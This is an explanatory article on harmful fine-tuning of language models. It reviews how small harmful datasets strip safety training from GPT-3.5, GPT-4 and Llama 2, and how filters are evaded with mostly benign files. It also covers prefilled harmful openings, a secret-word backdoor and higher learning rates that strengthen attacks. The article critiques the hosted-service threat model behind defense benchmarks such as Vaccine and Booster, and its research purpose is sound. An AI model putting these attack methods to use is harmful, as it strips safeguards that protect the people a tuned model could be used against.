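# The Fine-Tuning-as-a-Service Origins of Harmful Fine-Tuning Benchmarks

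## Fine-tuning, safety training and two ways of giving access to a model

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that deliberately or accidentally weakens a language model's safety alignment, the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It became a research subject in 2023, when companies had begun to let customers fine-tune commercial chat models on their own data. Researchers have since proposed many defenses. To test most of them, they fine-tune a safety-trained model on an ordinary task with a small share of harmful examples mixed in, then count how often the resulting model gives harmful answers. This procedure simulates a company training its own model on files its customers upload. Developers release many other models as files that anyone can download and retrain. How useful a test result is depends on which of these two kinds of access users have.

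### How fine-tuning works

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pre-training sets the weights using an enormous general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the most familiar kind, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely.

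*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of fine-tuning as maximizing the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to every token in the example answers, given the prompt and the answer so far. Most papers flip the sign and minimize a loss instead, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how steeply and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. Tokens to which the model gives a very low probability tend to produce large gradients, so training on them changes the model most.

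Suppose a travel agency wants a model that answers customers in its house style, and has 600 past exchanges to train on. In each step, the training program takes a batch of exchanges, say 20, computes the gradient on that batch and changes the weights slightly. An epoch is one full pass through the data, and its number of steps is the size of the training set divided by the batch size, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide explains. Here an epoch takes 30 steps, and three epochs take 90.

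The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A higher rate speeds up training but makes it less steady. *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, calls the learning rate "generally" the most important hyperparameter (a setting the trainer chooses rather than one the model learns). A schedule varies the rate over the run, often raising it briefly and then lowering it over a longer period. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. Adam, which language-model researchers commonly use, also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the change for each weight separately.

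Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, and every customized copy is as big as the original. Hu and colleagues devised LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, to avoid both problems. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. In GPT-3, a square weight matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, meaning that the inner dimension of the two thin matrices is 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customized version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions can share one copy of the original, so they need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. This is useful to a company with many customers,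 and Microsoft uses LoRA in its own fine-tuning service.

### Safety alignment and how it comes undone

A model that has only been pre-trained has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The pre-trained version gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the safety-aligned chat version gave none.

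Safety alignment is a further round of training that produces this difference. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. They may also use preference training, which either rewards the better answers among those the model generates or learns directly from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Like any other fine-tuning, these methods update the same weights through gradient steps scaled by a learning rate.

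Later training can undo alignment because it changes the same weights, and because alignment leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place. Much of alignment's effect is on the first few words of an answer. Once a model is made to start with something other than its usual refusal, the rest of a harmful answer follows much as it would have before alignment.

Experiments by Qi and colleagues support this account. When they forced the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. When they gave aligned models the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent. They then fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers, in batches of 64. The loss and gradients were largest at the first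 few tokens, as one would expect when a model that opens with "I cannot" is trained on answers that open differently. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps and 87.9 percent after six, which is at most four passes through the data. This was a small model of the Llama-2 generation, and the figures may not hold for every later model.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the weakness to the stock refusal phrase itself. In their sample, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information". They trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, and separately with one fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and the model learned both within about 100 steps. Refusals that explained what was wrong with the particular request behaved differently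 in training and survived further fine-tuning better. Even so, in one of their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained on such refusals went from 28.8 percent harmful answers to 58.7 percent after more fine-tuning.

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects several such findings, including that refusal depends on a small fraction of the neurons and that a single direction in the model's internal activations can control it. These explanations may well describe one narrow change at different levels. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) addresses why training on harmless data such as math problems can break a model's guardrails. It proposes that the first updates may leave the weights that matter for safety almost untouched, but that the path of gradient descent bends toward them as training continues.

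The definition of harmful fine-tuning therefore includes accidents. Someone may train on harmful answers to remove a model's refusals, collect a dataset without noticing that it contains harmful examples, or train on clean data and still lose part of the model's alignment. LoRA does not prevent the damage, even though its matrices are small. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports LoRA fine-tuning experiments in which harmful answers still increased with the share of harmful data.

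### One dataset under two arrangements

**Hosted fine-tuning.** Suppose first that the travel agency buys fine-tuning from the company that owns the model, which papers usually call fine-tuning-as-a-service. The agency uploads its 600 exchanges, so the provider can inspect them before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from the GPT-4o period, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds harmful material above a set severity, the training job fails. However, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag were enough to remove a model's refusals.

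The provider then runs the training, but the customer has some control over it, more than research papers on hosted fine-tuning tend to assume. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises customers to leave the settings blank at first so that OpenAI can choose defaults based on the size of the dataset. Customers who dislike the result can change the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning rate multiplier. OpenAI's example of a job record lists those three hyperparameters but no optimizer or schedule. The provider designed the procedure that customers adjust and can change it for all of them.

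Before the agency can use its model, the provider may test it. OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories of unsafe behavior, from harassment to advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft tests the model in simulated conversations, using thresholds that customers cannot change. A model that passes stays on the provider's machines. The agency receives an identifier and sends its own customers' questions to the model through the provider's programming interface, or API, but never handles the weights. Microsoft says that customers using one form of its service can delete the fine-tuned model but cannot download it.

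The provider can also end a customer's access. Repeated policy violations can lead OpenAI to cut off a customer's whole organization, according to its *Safety checks* page. Customers who follow the rules can also lose access if the provider closes the service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organizations that had never used the platform have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

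**Open weights.** Suppose the agency instead downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, retrain and run without the developer's involvement. The 600 exchanges stay on computers the agency owns or rents, so the developer never sees them and cannot screen them. The agency chooses the learning rate, the optimizer, the schedule, the number of steps and whether to use LoRA or train all the weights, and it can try many combinations. According to the Thinking Machines guide, the most accurate way to set hyperparameters is to sweep over a range of values and keep whichever works best, though this is slow and expensive.

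When training ends, the agency has a file containing the new model's weights. It can choose whether to test the model for safety, and no one else has to approve its use. The agency also controls how the model generates text. Like anyone with the weights, it can supply the first words of an answer, the method that got harmful answers out of aligned models without any training. Only the agency can switch off its copy. The original developer may withdraw the download or publish a safer version, but the agency's copy can still run because it doesn't need the developer's servers.

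For an honest travel agency, much of this is a matter of cost and convenience, but it matters more when the customer wants a model that will help with crimes. On a hosted service, that customer has to get harmful data past the filter, accept a training procedure that the provider may have modified to preserve refusals, and pass the safety test. The customer must then keep using the model on the servers of a company that can close the account. Open weights remove all of these obstacles. If a training attempt fails or ruins the model, the customer can try again from the original file with different settings, so any resistance to harmful fine-tuning has to be in the weights already.

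The Stanford HAI brief argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models close to those of open ones, since ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents had been enough to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. This is persuasive evidence that, at the time, a hosted service with weak defenses could be as easy to abuse as an open model. But a defense that works for a provider may not work after the weights are public, because it may depend partly on the provider's control over training and deployment.

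Researchers built the usual test of defenses for fine-tuning as a service. It fixes the training settings, as if a provider had chosen them, and the attacker supplies only harmful data. Yet papers often cite results from this test to support claims about open-weight models, where attackers choose both the data and the settings. If a defended model still refuses after one training run specified by the defender's side, it is unclear how much that shows about the runs an attacker would choose.

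## The provider's threat model and why researchers chose it

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants and controls, and what the defender controls. Most papers on defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume that the defender is a company that sells fine-tuning and the attacker is one of its customers. The customer chooses the data and the company does everything else. The researchers who first demonstrated these attacks, in late 2023, considered a wider problem. Some attacked models through a company's service, others attacked models they had downloaded, and both kinds of attack worked.

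### The attack studies of 2023

The Stanford HAI brief's example of breaking GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents matches an attack in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They took harmful requests and answers from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, uploaded 10, 50 or 100 of them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained for five epochs. They tested the model on 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent with 10 training examples, and to 91.8 percent with 100.

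The same attack on downloaded Llama-2-7b-Chat weights raised the share of answers given the worst grade from 0.3 percent to 50 percent with 10 examples and 80 percent with 100. The 10-example attack took five training steps.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's safeguards. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training.) GPT-4 would not write the harmful answers they needed as training data, so they got them from a weaker model, an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B. After they discarded the harmless answers, 340 prompt-answer pairs remained. Training on those pairs raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers on 59 test prompts from 6.8 to 94.9 percent, while its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by at most about three percentage points. They estimated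 the total cost at under $245.

Two other groups worked only with downloaded weights. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful questions and answers, which took an hour or less on one graphics processor (GPU). They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that the training data did not cover. The original models gave forbidden answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of the questions, and after training every model did so for at least 98 percent.

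Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that fine-tuning can undo safety training even in large models. With one GPU and less than $200, they used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's chat models at three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. The largest model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 5 after it. They withheld the training data and the altered weights to prevent misuse, and urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing a model.

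The four studies used different test questions and judged answers differently, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the models or methods. In all four, the main attack used only harmful data, but Qi and colleagues also tried some mixtures of harmful examples and refusals. To test refusals as a possible defense, they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, which cut the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8 to 23 percent. They also used refusals to hide an attack. The resulting model gave worst-grade answers to only 4.2 percent of ordinary harmful prompts, but to 63.3 percent when a few secret words followed the prompt. Neither mixture included data for an ordinary task that a paying customer might have.

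That kind of mixture appeared by December 2023, when *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's service. The service's filter blocked the dataset from the earlier GPT-4 study but let through mostly benign datasets with less than 1 percent harmful examples, which were enough to produce targeted harmful behavior. The benign mixture is therefore slightly older than the defense papers that made it standard. It helped get harmful examples past a hosted service's filter, so people training a downloaded model have no need for it.

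### How the defense papers narrowed the problem

Qi and colleagues' threat model covered attackers who held an open model's weights and attackers who could only upload a file to a vendor. In both cases, the attacker designed the training data, and training followed the procedure that the vendor recommended or enforced. The researchers assumed this default procedure so that their results would also apply to closed services.

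Assuming that an attacker can use only the default settings is cautious in a study of attacks, because any attack that works with those settings is also available to an attacker who can change them. The assumption favors the defender in a study of defenses, because a defense that survives the default settings may fail under others.

The defense papers kept the assumption but stopped considering an attacker who has the model's weights. In *Vaccine*, first posted in February 2024, Huang, Hu and Liu say their threat model follows Qi and colleagues, but they describe only a hosted service. A customer uploads N examples. A fraction p of them, called the harmful ratio, are harmful, and the rest belong to an ordinary task. If N is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the file has 100 harmful examples and 900 ordinary ones. The provider fine-tunes its aligned model on this file and serves the result from its own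 machines.

They cite six studies for the claim that a little harmful data mixed into benign data can break alignment, including the four attack studies that had mainly used harmful data alone. Those studies support the broader claim that a small number of harmful examples is enough, but they provide less evidence about how well a few harmful examples work among many ordinary ones.

The mixture makes sense from a provider's point of view. Customers pay for a model that does their task well, so a provider cannot accept a defense that keeps the model safe but useless. The harmful examples in the file represent those the provider's filter missed. Huang and colleagues thought it almost impossible to catch all of them, and Qi and colleagues' tests of filters support this. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of their 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the answers, and the screening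 on the fine-tuning service stopped none of the 100. GPT-4 labeled all 100 harmful when used to grade them, so better filters were possible. But it did not flag another set of ten examples, which contained nothing overtly harmful and taught the fine-tuned model to adopt a completely obedient persona.

The economics of a hosted service also influenced the design of Vaccine, an alignment-stage defense. During safety training, Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations in the direction that most damages its safe answers, and trains the model to give those answers anyway. Huang and colleagues chose this stage because a provider aligns a model once but fine-tunes it for every customer, so extra computation during fine-tuning would add to the cost of every job. They also required the defense to work without knowledge of the customer's data, which the provider doesn't have during alignment.

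Vaccine was designed for a provider that fine-tunes models on its own server for paying customers. It is easy to read as a defense for open-weight models because the developer of such a model, like the provider, has to act before it knows what data others will use.

In their survey, first released in September 2024, Huang and colleagues set out the roles as explicit rules. Users decide what data to upload but do not control the training process or its hyperparameters. The provider controls alignment, fine-tuning and deployment, and may filter or change the uploaded data. It also has two datasets for building defenses, one that pairs harmful questions with safe answers and another that pairs them with harmful answers. The attack data may not include any examples from the second set, because success against examples used to build a defense would be weak evidence that it works.

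Under these rules, a defense succeeds if the model's harmfulness stays low after enough training on the user's data and the model does the user's task about as well as it would have without the defense. If p is zero, the attack becomes fine-tuning on benign data, which the survey treats as a special case of the same problem.

Huang and colleagues explain that they wrote these rules because the early attack studies had not explicitly constructed a threat model, though Qi and colleagues had devoted a section to one. Their threat model included people with direct access to the weights.

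### What the attacker is supposed to want

The survey gives two reasons why a customer might upload harmful data. The first is to get the provider into trouble. The customer uploads harmful examples, waits for the provider to train and deploy the model, and then sends it harmful requests. Huang and colleagues argue that the provider cannot deny liability for the answers because they come from its server. They mention SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, as the kind of law that could give customers this incentive.

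In the second case, the customer doesn't know that the data is harmful or can't check it. For instance, the travel agency's 600 past exchanges might include a few in which an employee explained how to lie on a visa application. Huang and colleagues consider this case more common, but they worry more about the first because legal trouble could permanently close a fine-tuning service.

A customer could plausibly make the model harmful by accident. It is less plausible that a customer would do so to frame the provider, since the provider has the uploaded file and could use it to show who made the model misbehave. How much this evidence would help depends on the law. If the law held the provider responsible for anything its servers send out, as it might, the provider would have reason to fear even a plot that was easy to trace to the customer.

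Neither reason covers a customer who just wants the harmful answers. The 2023 studies were largely about such customers. Zhan and colleagues pointed out that a malicious user may attack a stronger hosted model to get information that weaker, uncensored models don't have. This customer cares about what the finished model can do and would use any training setting the service allowed.

These differences affect how a defense should be tested. A test with a small share of harmful data and ordinary training settings represents a careless customer fairly well. It may also represent a malicious customer who is hiding from a filter, if the service fixes the settings. A malicious user who has the weights can choose any share of harmful data and any settings.

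### The case against studying open weights

In an appendix to the survey, Huang and colleagues explain why they prefer the hosted setting. The appendix is a set of questions and answers, which they present as personal opinions. The seventh question is why researchers should consider fine-tuning as a service rather than users who fine-tune a model themselves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some defenses aim to protect a model even when users control the weights, the training and the deployment, but they have two objections to that goal.

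One question is why attackers would want to attack their own model, and why the developer should worry if they did. Users might include harmful examples by accident, but they would still have chosen the data, run the training and put the model into service, so the developer is not clearly responsible for what the model writes.

This argument leaves out everyone except the user and the developer. Suppose a fraudster downloads a safety-trained chat model and fine-tunes it on a small collection of phishing messages until it will write new ones on request. The fraudster wants a working tool and does not want to harm the model or its developer. The victims are the people who receive the messages, and they lose money whether or not a court would blame the developer.

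Yang and colleagues had this sort of misuse in mind when they attacked downloaded models. They reasoned that criminals need a model with knowledge of programming, chemistry or whatever else their plan requires, so they checked whether the attack had damaged the models' general abilities. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average score across six benchmarks fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. Lermen and colleagues also found that general performance was much the same after their attack. Someone who wanted to harm other people would therefore have a motive to make such a model, because it would still be useful to them.

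Elsewhere in the survey, Huang and colleagues suggest that a user may attack an open-weight model in order to blame the publisher for the model's weak alignment. This is similar to the plot against the hosted provider, and it again leaves out the fraudster, who would want the model to go unnoticed.

Their other objection is that defense seems very hard when users control the training. In their extreme example, a user who already has a model with broken alignment falsely claims to have made it from the developer's release. No safeguard in the released weights could prevent that. Even in ordinary cases, they add, users could keep training until the alignment broke.

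A fine-tuning defense meant to protect the developer's reputation can't stop false accusations, since these require no fine-tuning. Protecting an open model can prevent harm only if unprotected models can't do the same work, because a fraudster who already has an equally capable model without safeguards gains nothing from breaking a protected one. This seriously limits what such a defense can achieve, but there is still a reason to protect the most capable open models.

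The point about further training is about how likely researchers are to solve the problem, not whether the risk exists. By the time Vaccine appeared, researchers had removed the safeguards from downloaded models of several sizes for at most a few hundred dollars. If no defense can stop this, anyone deciding whether to release weights has more reason to worry.

The hosted setting is tractable, which can be a good reason to choose a research problem. The provider can intervene at many points, so researchers have more kinds of defense to try. Researchers can also play both provider and customer on their own machines, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested Vaccine on open models such as Llama 2. The attack is a file with a known proportion of harmful data, which other groups can reproduce. These conveniences probably helped the hosted threat model spread, though the survey does not mention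 them.

The survey is also frank about the limits of this choice, describing the outlook for defending open-weight models against their own users as "pessimistic." It therefore doesn't support later claims that a defense tested only in the hosted setting also protects released weights.

### The settings that real services offer

The assumption that customers cannot control the training was nearly true in 2023. Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues reported that the number of epochs was the only hyperparameter they could set through OpenAI's service. But that setting could decide whether an attack worked. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples of the obedient persona, 7.3 percent of its answers received the worst grade after three epochs, 49.1 percent after five and 87.3 percent after ten. A test fixed at three epochs would have made this attack look almost harmless.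 With 100 openly harmful examples, though, the number of epochs made little difference.

OpenAI, which runs the largest hosted service, has since let customers adjust the batch size and a learning rate multiplier too. Qi and colleagues had already found, when fine-tuning Llama 2 on benign data, that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. The survey also notes that in December 2024 OpenAI added reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on example answers.

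This does not make the provider's threat model wrong, because a provider can limit the values that customers choose or stop offering a setting that proves dangerous. It can also withdraw the service, as OpenAI is doing. "Full control" describes what a provider could do. How much of that control it uses is a commercial decision, and a company that sells customization has a reason to offer more settings. To model such a company closely, a defense paper would test the whole range of values that customers can select.

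Thinking Machines went further with Tinker, a training service that lets users write their own training loop. This loop chooses the next batch of examples, computes the loss, updates the weights and decides when to stop. Users therefore take over much of what the survey assigns to the provider, although the computation runs on the company's machines.

A company that lets users write their own training loops can still inspect the data it receives and close accounts. A fine-tuning-stage defense is harder for it to apply, because such a defense changes the training procedure, which the user wrote. The company could build the defense into the operations that users call from their loops, but the defense would then have to work with loops the company had never seen. And if the base model's weights are public, a user whose job the company rejects can download them and run the same loop on a rented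 GPU.

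## The standard recipe, setting by setting

Huang and colleagues' experiments with Vaccine became the template for later tests of defenses. Some of the settings follow from their stated assumptions about providers and customers. They chose others for convenience, and for some of these they gave a reason from a provider's point of view only in their later survey.

### The model and its first round of training

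The main experiments start from the pre-trained Llama2-7B, before Meta's safety training. Huang and colleagues aligned it themselves with examples from BeaverTails, a public question-and-answer dataset that includes both safe and unsafe answers to harmful questions. They sampled 2,000 harmful questions with safe answers and trained on them for 50 epochs in batches of 5, for a total of 20,000 steps. They chose these settings to reduce the training loss to about 0.01.

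In the survey, Huang and colleagues explain that they needed an unaligned model because they wanted to track its loss on the alignment data, which required having that data. Starting from an unaligned model also fits their threat model, which assumes that the same company aligns and fine-tunes the model and still has the safety examples. Researchers also have to do the alignment themselves to test a defense such as Vaccine, because it replaces ordinary safety training.

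As a result, the "aligned model" in these tests is a research model that learned to refuse from a few thousand examples at most. Commercial chat models usually go through preference training as well, and Huang and colleagues list Vaccine's weak extension to preference training as a limitation. Results on the research model may still hold for a commercial one, but that needs a separate test.

### The customer's file

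The threat model describes the file as a sample from a mixture of two distributions:

D_user = (1 − p) D_benign + p D_harmful

Here D_benign is the distribution of examples for the customer's task, D_harmful is the distribution of harmful examples, and p is the harmful ratio. (Vaccine uses λ in place of 1 − p.) In the experiments, the researchers fix the number of harmful examples rather than sampling it. By default, n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, so 100 examples are harmful.

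The harmful examples are unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The alignment examples and the harmful test questions come from the same collection, although the test questions do not appear in training. This setup assumes that the provider's safety data is much like the harmful data customers upload. *Booster* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) makes the assumption explicit. It presents an alignment-stage defense that trains on its own harmful examples, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's but with no overlap. A provider may be able to anticipate common kinds of misuse this well, but it would have more trouble with a customer whose harmful data is unlike anything in its collection.

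Four public datasets stand in for the customer's task:

- SST2 asks whether a sentence, often from a film review, is positive or negative.
- AGNEWS asks for the topic of a news article: world, sports, business, or science and technology.
- GSM8K consists of math word problems with worked solutions.
- AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests, such as how to do a leg exercise. The training answers come from GPT-4.

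The survey says only that SST2 reflects one possible use of fine-tuning and that the data is public. This suggests a broader assumption that a customer brings a well-defined task on which the provider can measure success. The first three datasets fit this assumption well because each question has one right answer. AlpacaEval is closer to what the travel agency needs, which is whole replies in a certain style.

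The effect of a 10 percent harmful ratio also depends on the task, because p counts examples, not words. An SST2 answer is a single word, while a harmful answer may run to several sentences. Suppose a file has 1,000 examples, with 60 tokens in each harmful answer and one in each SST2 answer. It then holds 6,000 tokens of harmful answers and 900 of benign ones, so harmful answers make up 87 percent of the answer tokens. If the training program averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, one harmful example in a batch of five supplies 60 of the 64 tokens and dominates that step. If the program averages within each example first, the harmful example counts for a fifth of the loss. On AlpacaEval, where benign answers are also long, the two methods give more similar results.

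### How much harmful training the file produces

With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 5, one epoch takes 200 steps. Huang and colleagues train for 20 epochs on SST2 and AGNEWS, or 4,000 steps per run. Each of the 100 harmful examples appears 20 times, so a run includes 2,000 presentations of harmful examples and 18,000 of benign ones.

The harmful examples are spread thinly over the steps. About 59 percent of random batches of five contain none of them (0.9⁵), 33 percent contain exactly one, and 8 percent contain two or more. Only about one batch in 100,000 is entirely harmful, so one is very unlikely to occur in 4,000 steps. Most steps therefore train the model only on the customer's task, and nearly all the others train it on both the task and harmful answers.

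The standard recipe presents harmful examples many more times than the early attacks did. Qi and colleagues' smallest attack trained on ten harmful examples for five epochs, for a total of 50 presentations, and used no benign data. The standard recipe has 40 times as many harmful presentations, but it mixes them with benign examples and uses a low learning rate. It is hard to tell from these counts alone which attack is stronger, because the effect of each presentation depends on the learning rate and the rest of the batch.

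A fixed ratio also doesn't keep the attack the same across tasks. For GSM8K, Huang and colleagues report a file size of 5,000 in their main text and 4,000 in an appendix, and they train for 50 epochs. With the larger file and p = 0.1, the run has 50,000 steps and 25,000 presentations of harmful examples, more than twelve times as many as on SST2. An undefended model's harmful score was higher after GSM8K than after SST2 in Vaccine's experiments (68.4 against 52.8), but lower in Booster's (14.8 against 33.7), where both tasks had 1,000 examples and 20 epochs. The models in the two papers were also aligned differently, so the amount of training may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that only the benign task differs between two columns of results.

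### Why one example in ten

Vaccine's tests cover ratios from 0 to 0.2, and the defense's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank as the ratio rose. Huang and colleagues replied that high ratios are less common in practice because the provider's conventional screening would identify such files more easily. This stated assumption about the provider makes the ratios where the defense is weakest seem less important.

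The argument is convincing for a file that is mostly harmful. It is less clear that screening would stop a file with 200 harmful examples and pass one with 100. Even a poor filter that recognizes only one harmful example in 20, independently each time, would have a more than 99 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100. For the standard file to get through, the provider has to tolerate some flags. It may well have to, because filters also flag innocent examples, and a company can't turn away every customer whose file triggers a flag. The ratio that gets through then depends on the filter's error rates and the company's threshold. The recipe includes neither, so it doesn't show that 10 percent is realistic. The datasets that Pelrine and colleagues got past OpenAI's filter in 2023 had less than 1 percent harmful examples.

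In Booster, Huang and colleagues also assume that the harmful and benign examples in a file are "inseparable," meaning that the provider cannot pick out the harmful ones and delete them. This is in tension with the appeal to screening, because if it were strictly true, screening would not prevent a harmful ratio of 50 percent or more. Both assumptions can hold if a filter can detect that a file as a whole looks suspicious but cannot identify which examples are harmful. Some filters plausibly fit this narrow description, but a provider with a better filter would face a different problem.

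Vaccine's default ratio is also a little uncertain. Huang and colleagues give it as 0.1, but in their comparisons across models and tasks, the Llama2-7B results on SST2 are identical to those they report for p = 0.05. Those comparisons therefore seem to have used 50 harmful examples in a file of 1,000.

### The learning rate

Huang and colleagues fine-tune at a learning rate of 1e-5, a hundredth of the rate they use for alignment. They also run alignment for five times as many steps. They explain in an appendix that higher fine-tuning rates made the harmful effect stronger without improving accuracy on the customer's task.

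In the survey, Huang and colleagues present the same observation as a business decision. They write that the small rate is enough to learn the task without significantly raising the harmful score, which makes it "preferable for a mainstream service provider." The provider assumption is more explicit in this setting than in any other.

If two learning rates teach the task equally well, a provider should use the one that does less damage. But that choice is itself a safety measure. The researchers chose the learning rate partly because it weakened the attack, then tested their defense against the weakened attack, so the resulting score measures the combined effect of the defense and the learning rate.

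An attacker with the weights would draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation. If a higher rate makes the model more harmful without reducing its accuracy, the attacker should use it. The recipe's most carefully justified setting is therefore one of the least suitable for testing open weights.

### LoRA, epochs and the remaining settings

Huang and colleagues gave different reasons for using LoRA in the two papers. Vaccine cites limited computing resources; all its experiments ran on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The later survey says that LoRA speeds up training and is light enough for a large service, which Microsoft's use of LoRA supports. Both reasons can be true, but their order suggests that the researchers first chose LoRA to save computing resources and later justified it on commercial grounds.

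Vaccine's adapters (the pairs of thin matrices that LoRA trains) have rank 8 and apply to the model's attention modules. The researchers train one adapter during alignment, merge it into the model and then train a new one on the customer's data. Using a single adapter for both stages gave a higher harmful score on SST2, with or without Vaccine. The two-adapter arrangement suits a provider that aligns a model and then adds a separate small adapter for each customer. An attacker who has the weights may use the same arrangement to save memory but could also train every weight.

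The number of epochs depends on the customer's task. According to the survey, 20 epochs on SST2 bring the fine-tuning loss almost to zero, while Vaccine uses 50 epochs for GSM8K because that task takes longer to learn. Neither paper ties the number to a provider, but we can easily infer the assumption that a company trains until the model has learned the customer's examples, since the customer pays for that. An attacker would instead check whether the model gives useful harmful answers, and could stop much earlier or continue much longer.

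The batch size of 5 comes from the alignment stage. Huang and colleagues found that larger batches tended to leave the model stuck at a high alignment loss, and they kept the same size for fine-tuning. A provider with many GPUs might prefer larger batches. The batch size determines how often harmful examples share a step with benign ones, as the arithmetic above shows, so it could affect the attack's strength, though no one seems to have chosen it with the attack in mind.

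The optimizer is AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In their survey, Huang and colleagues simply call it standard. In Vaccine, the learning rate rises during the first 10 percent of the run and then falls along a cosine curve. On SST2, the rate takes 400 steps, or two epochs, to reach 1e-5 and is below that value for most of the run. This setup seems to assume that the provider picks a conventional procedure and the customer accepts it, though this is again an inference.

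A less visible setting is the template around every prompt, which introduces the prompt as an instruction and asks for a response. The researchers use the same template for alignment, fine-tuning and collecting the model's answers. A provider can require this consistency in its customers' files, but someone who runs the model on their own can use any wording.

### What later papers kept and changed

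Researchers kept using the recipe after the circumstances in which it was first chosen had passed. Booster followed Vaccine later in 2024. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same test for a post-fine-tuning defense. In March 2026, *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used it for a defense that changes both alignment and fine-tuning. In September, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined Vaccine and Booster in a defense called VaccineBooster, and kept the threat model but changed the data completely. The table gives each paper's default settings, with other main test models in parentheses.

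| Defense | Model | p | n | Learning rate | Benign tasks | Stated threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B (Opt-2.7B, Vicuna-7B) | 0.1 | 1,000; 5,000 or 4,000 for GSM8K; 700 for AlpacaEval | 1e-5 | SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | Customer uploads a mixed file; provider aligns, fine-tunes and serves the model |
| Booster, Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B (Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B) | 0.1 | 1,000; 700 for AlpacaEval | 1e-5 | The same four | As for Vaccine; provider cannot separate harmful from benign examples |
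| Panacea, Wang and colleagues | Llama2-7B (Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B) | 0.1 | 1,000; 700 for AlpacaEval | 2e-5 | The same four, with GSM8K as default | As for Booster |
| Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues | Llama2-7B (Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B) | 0.2 | 1,000; 700 for AlpacaEval | 1e-5 | The same four, with GSM8K as default | Customer uploads a mixed file; provider has full control of fine-tuning |
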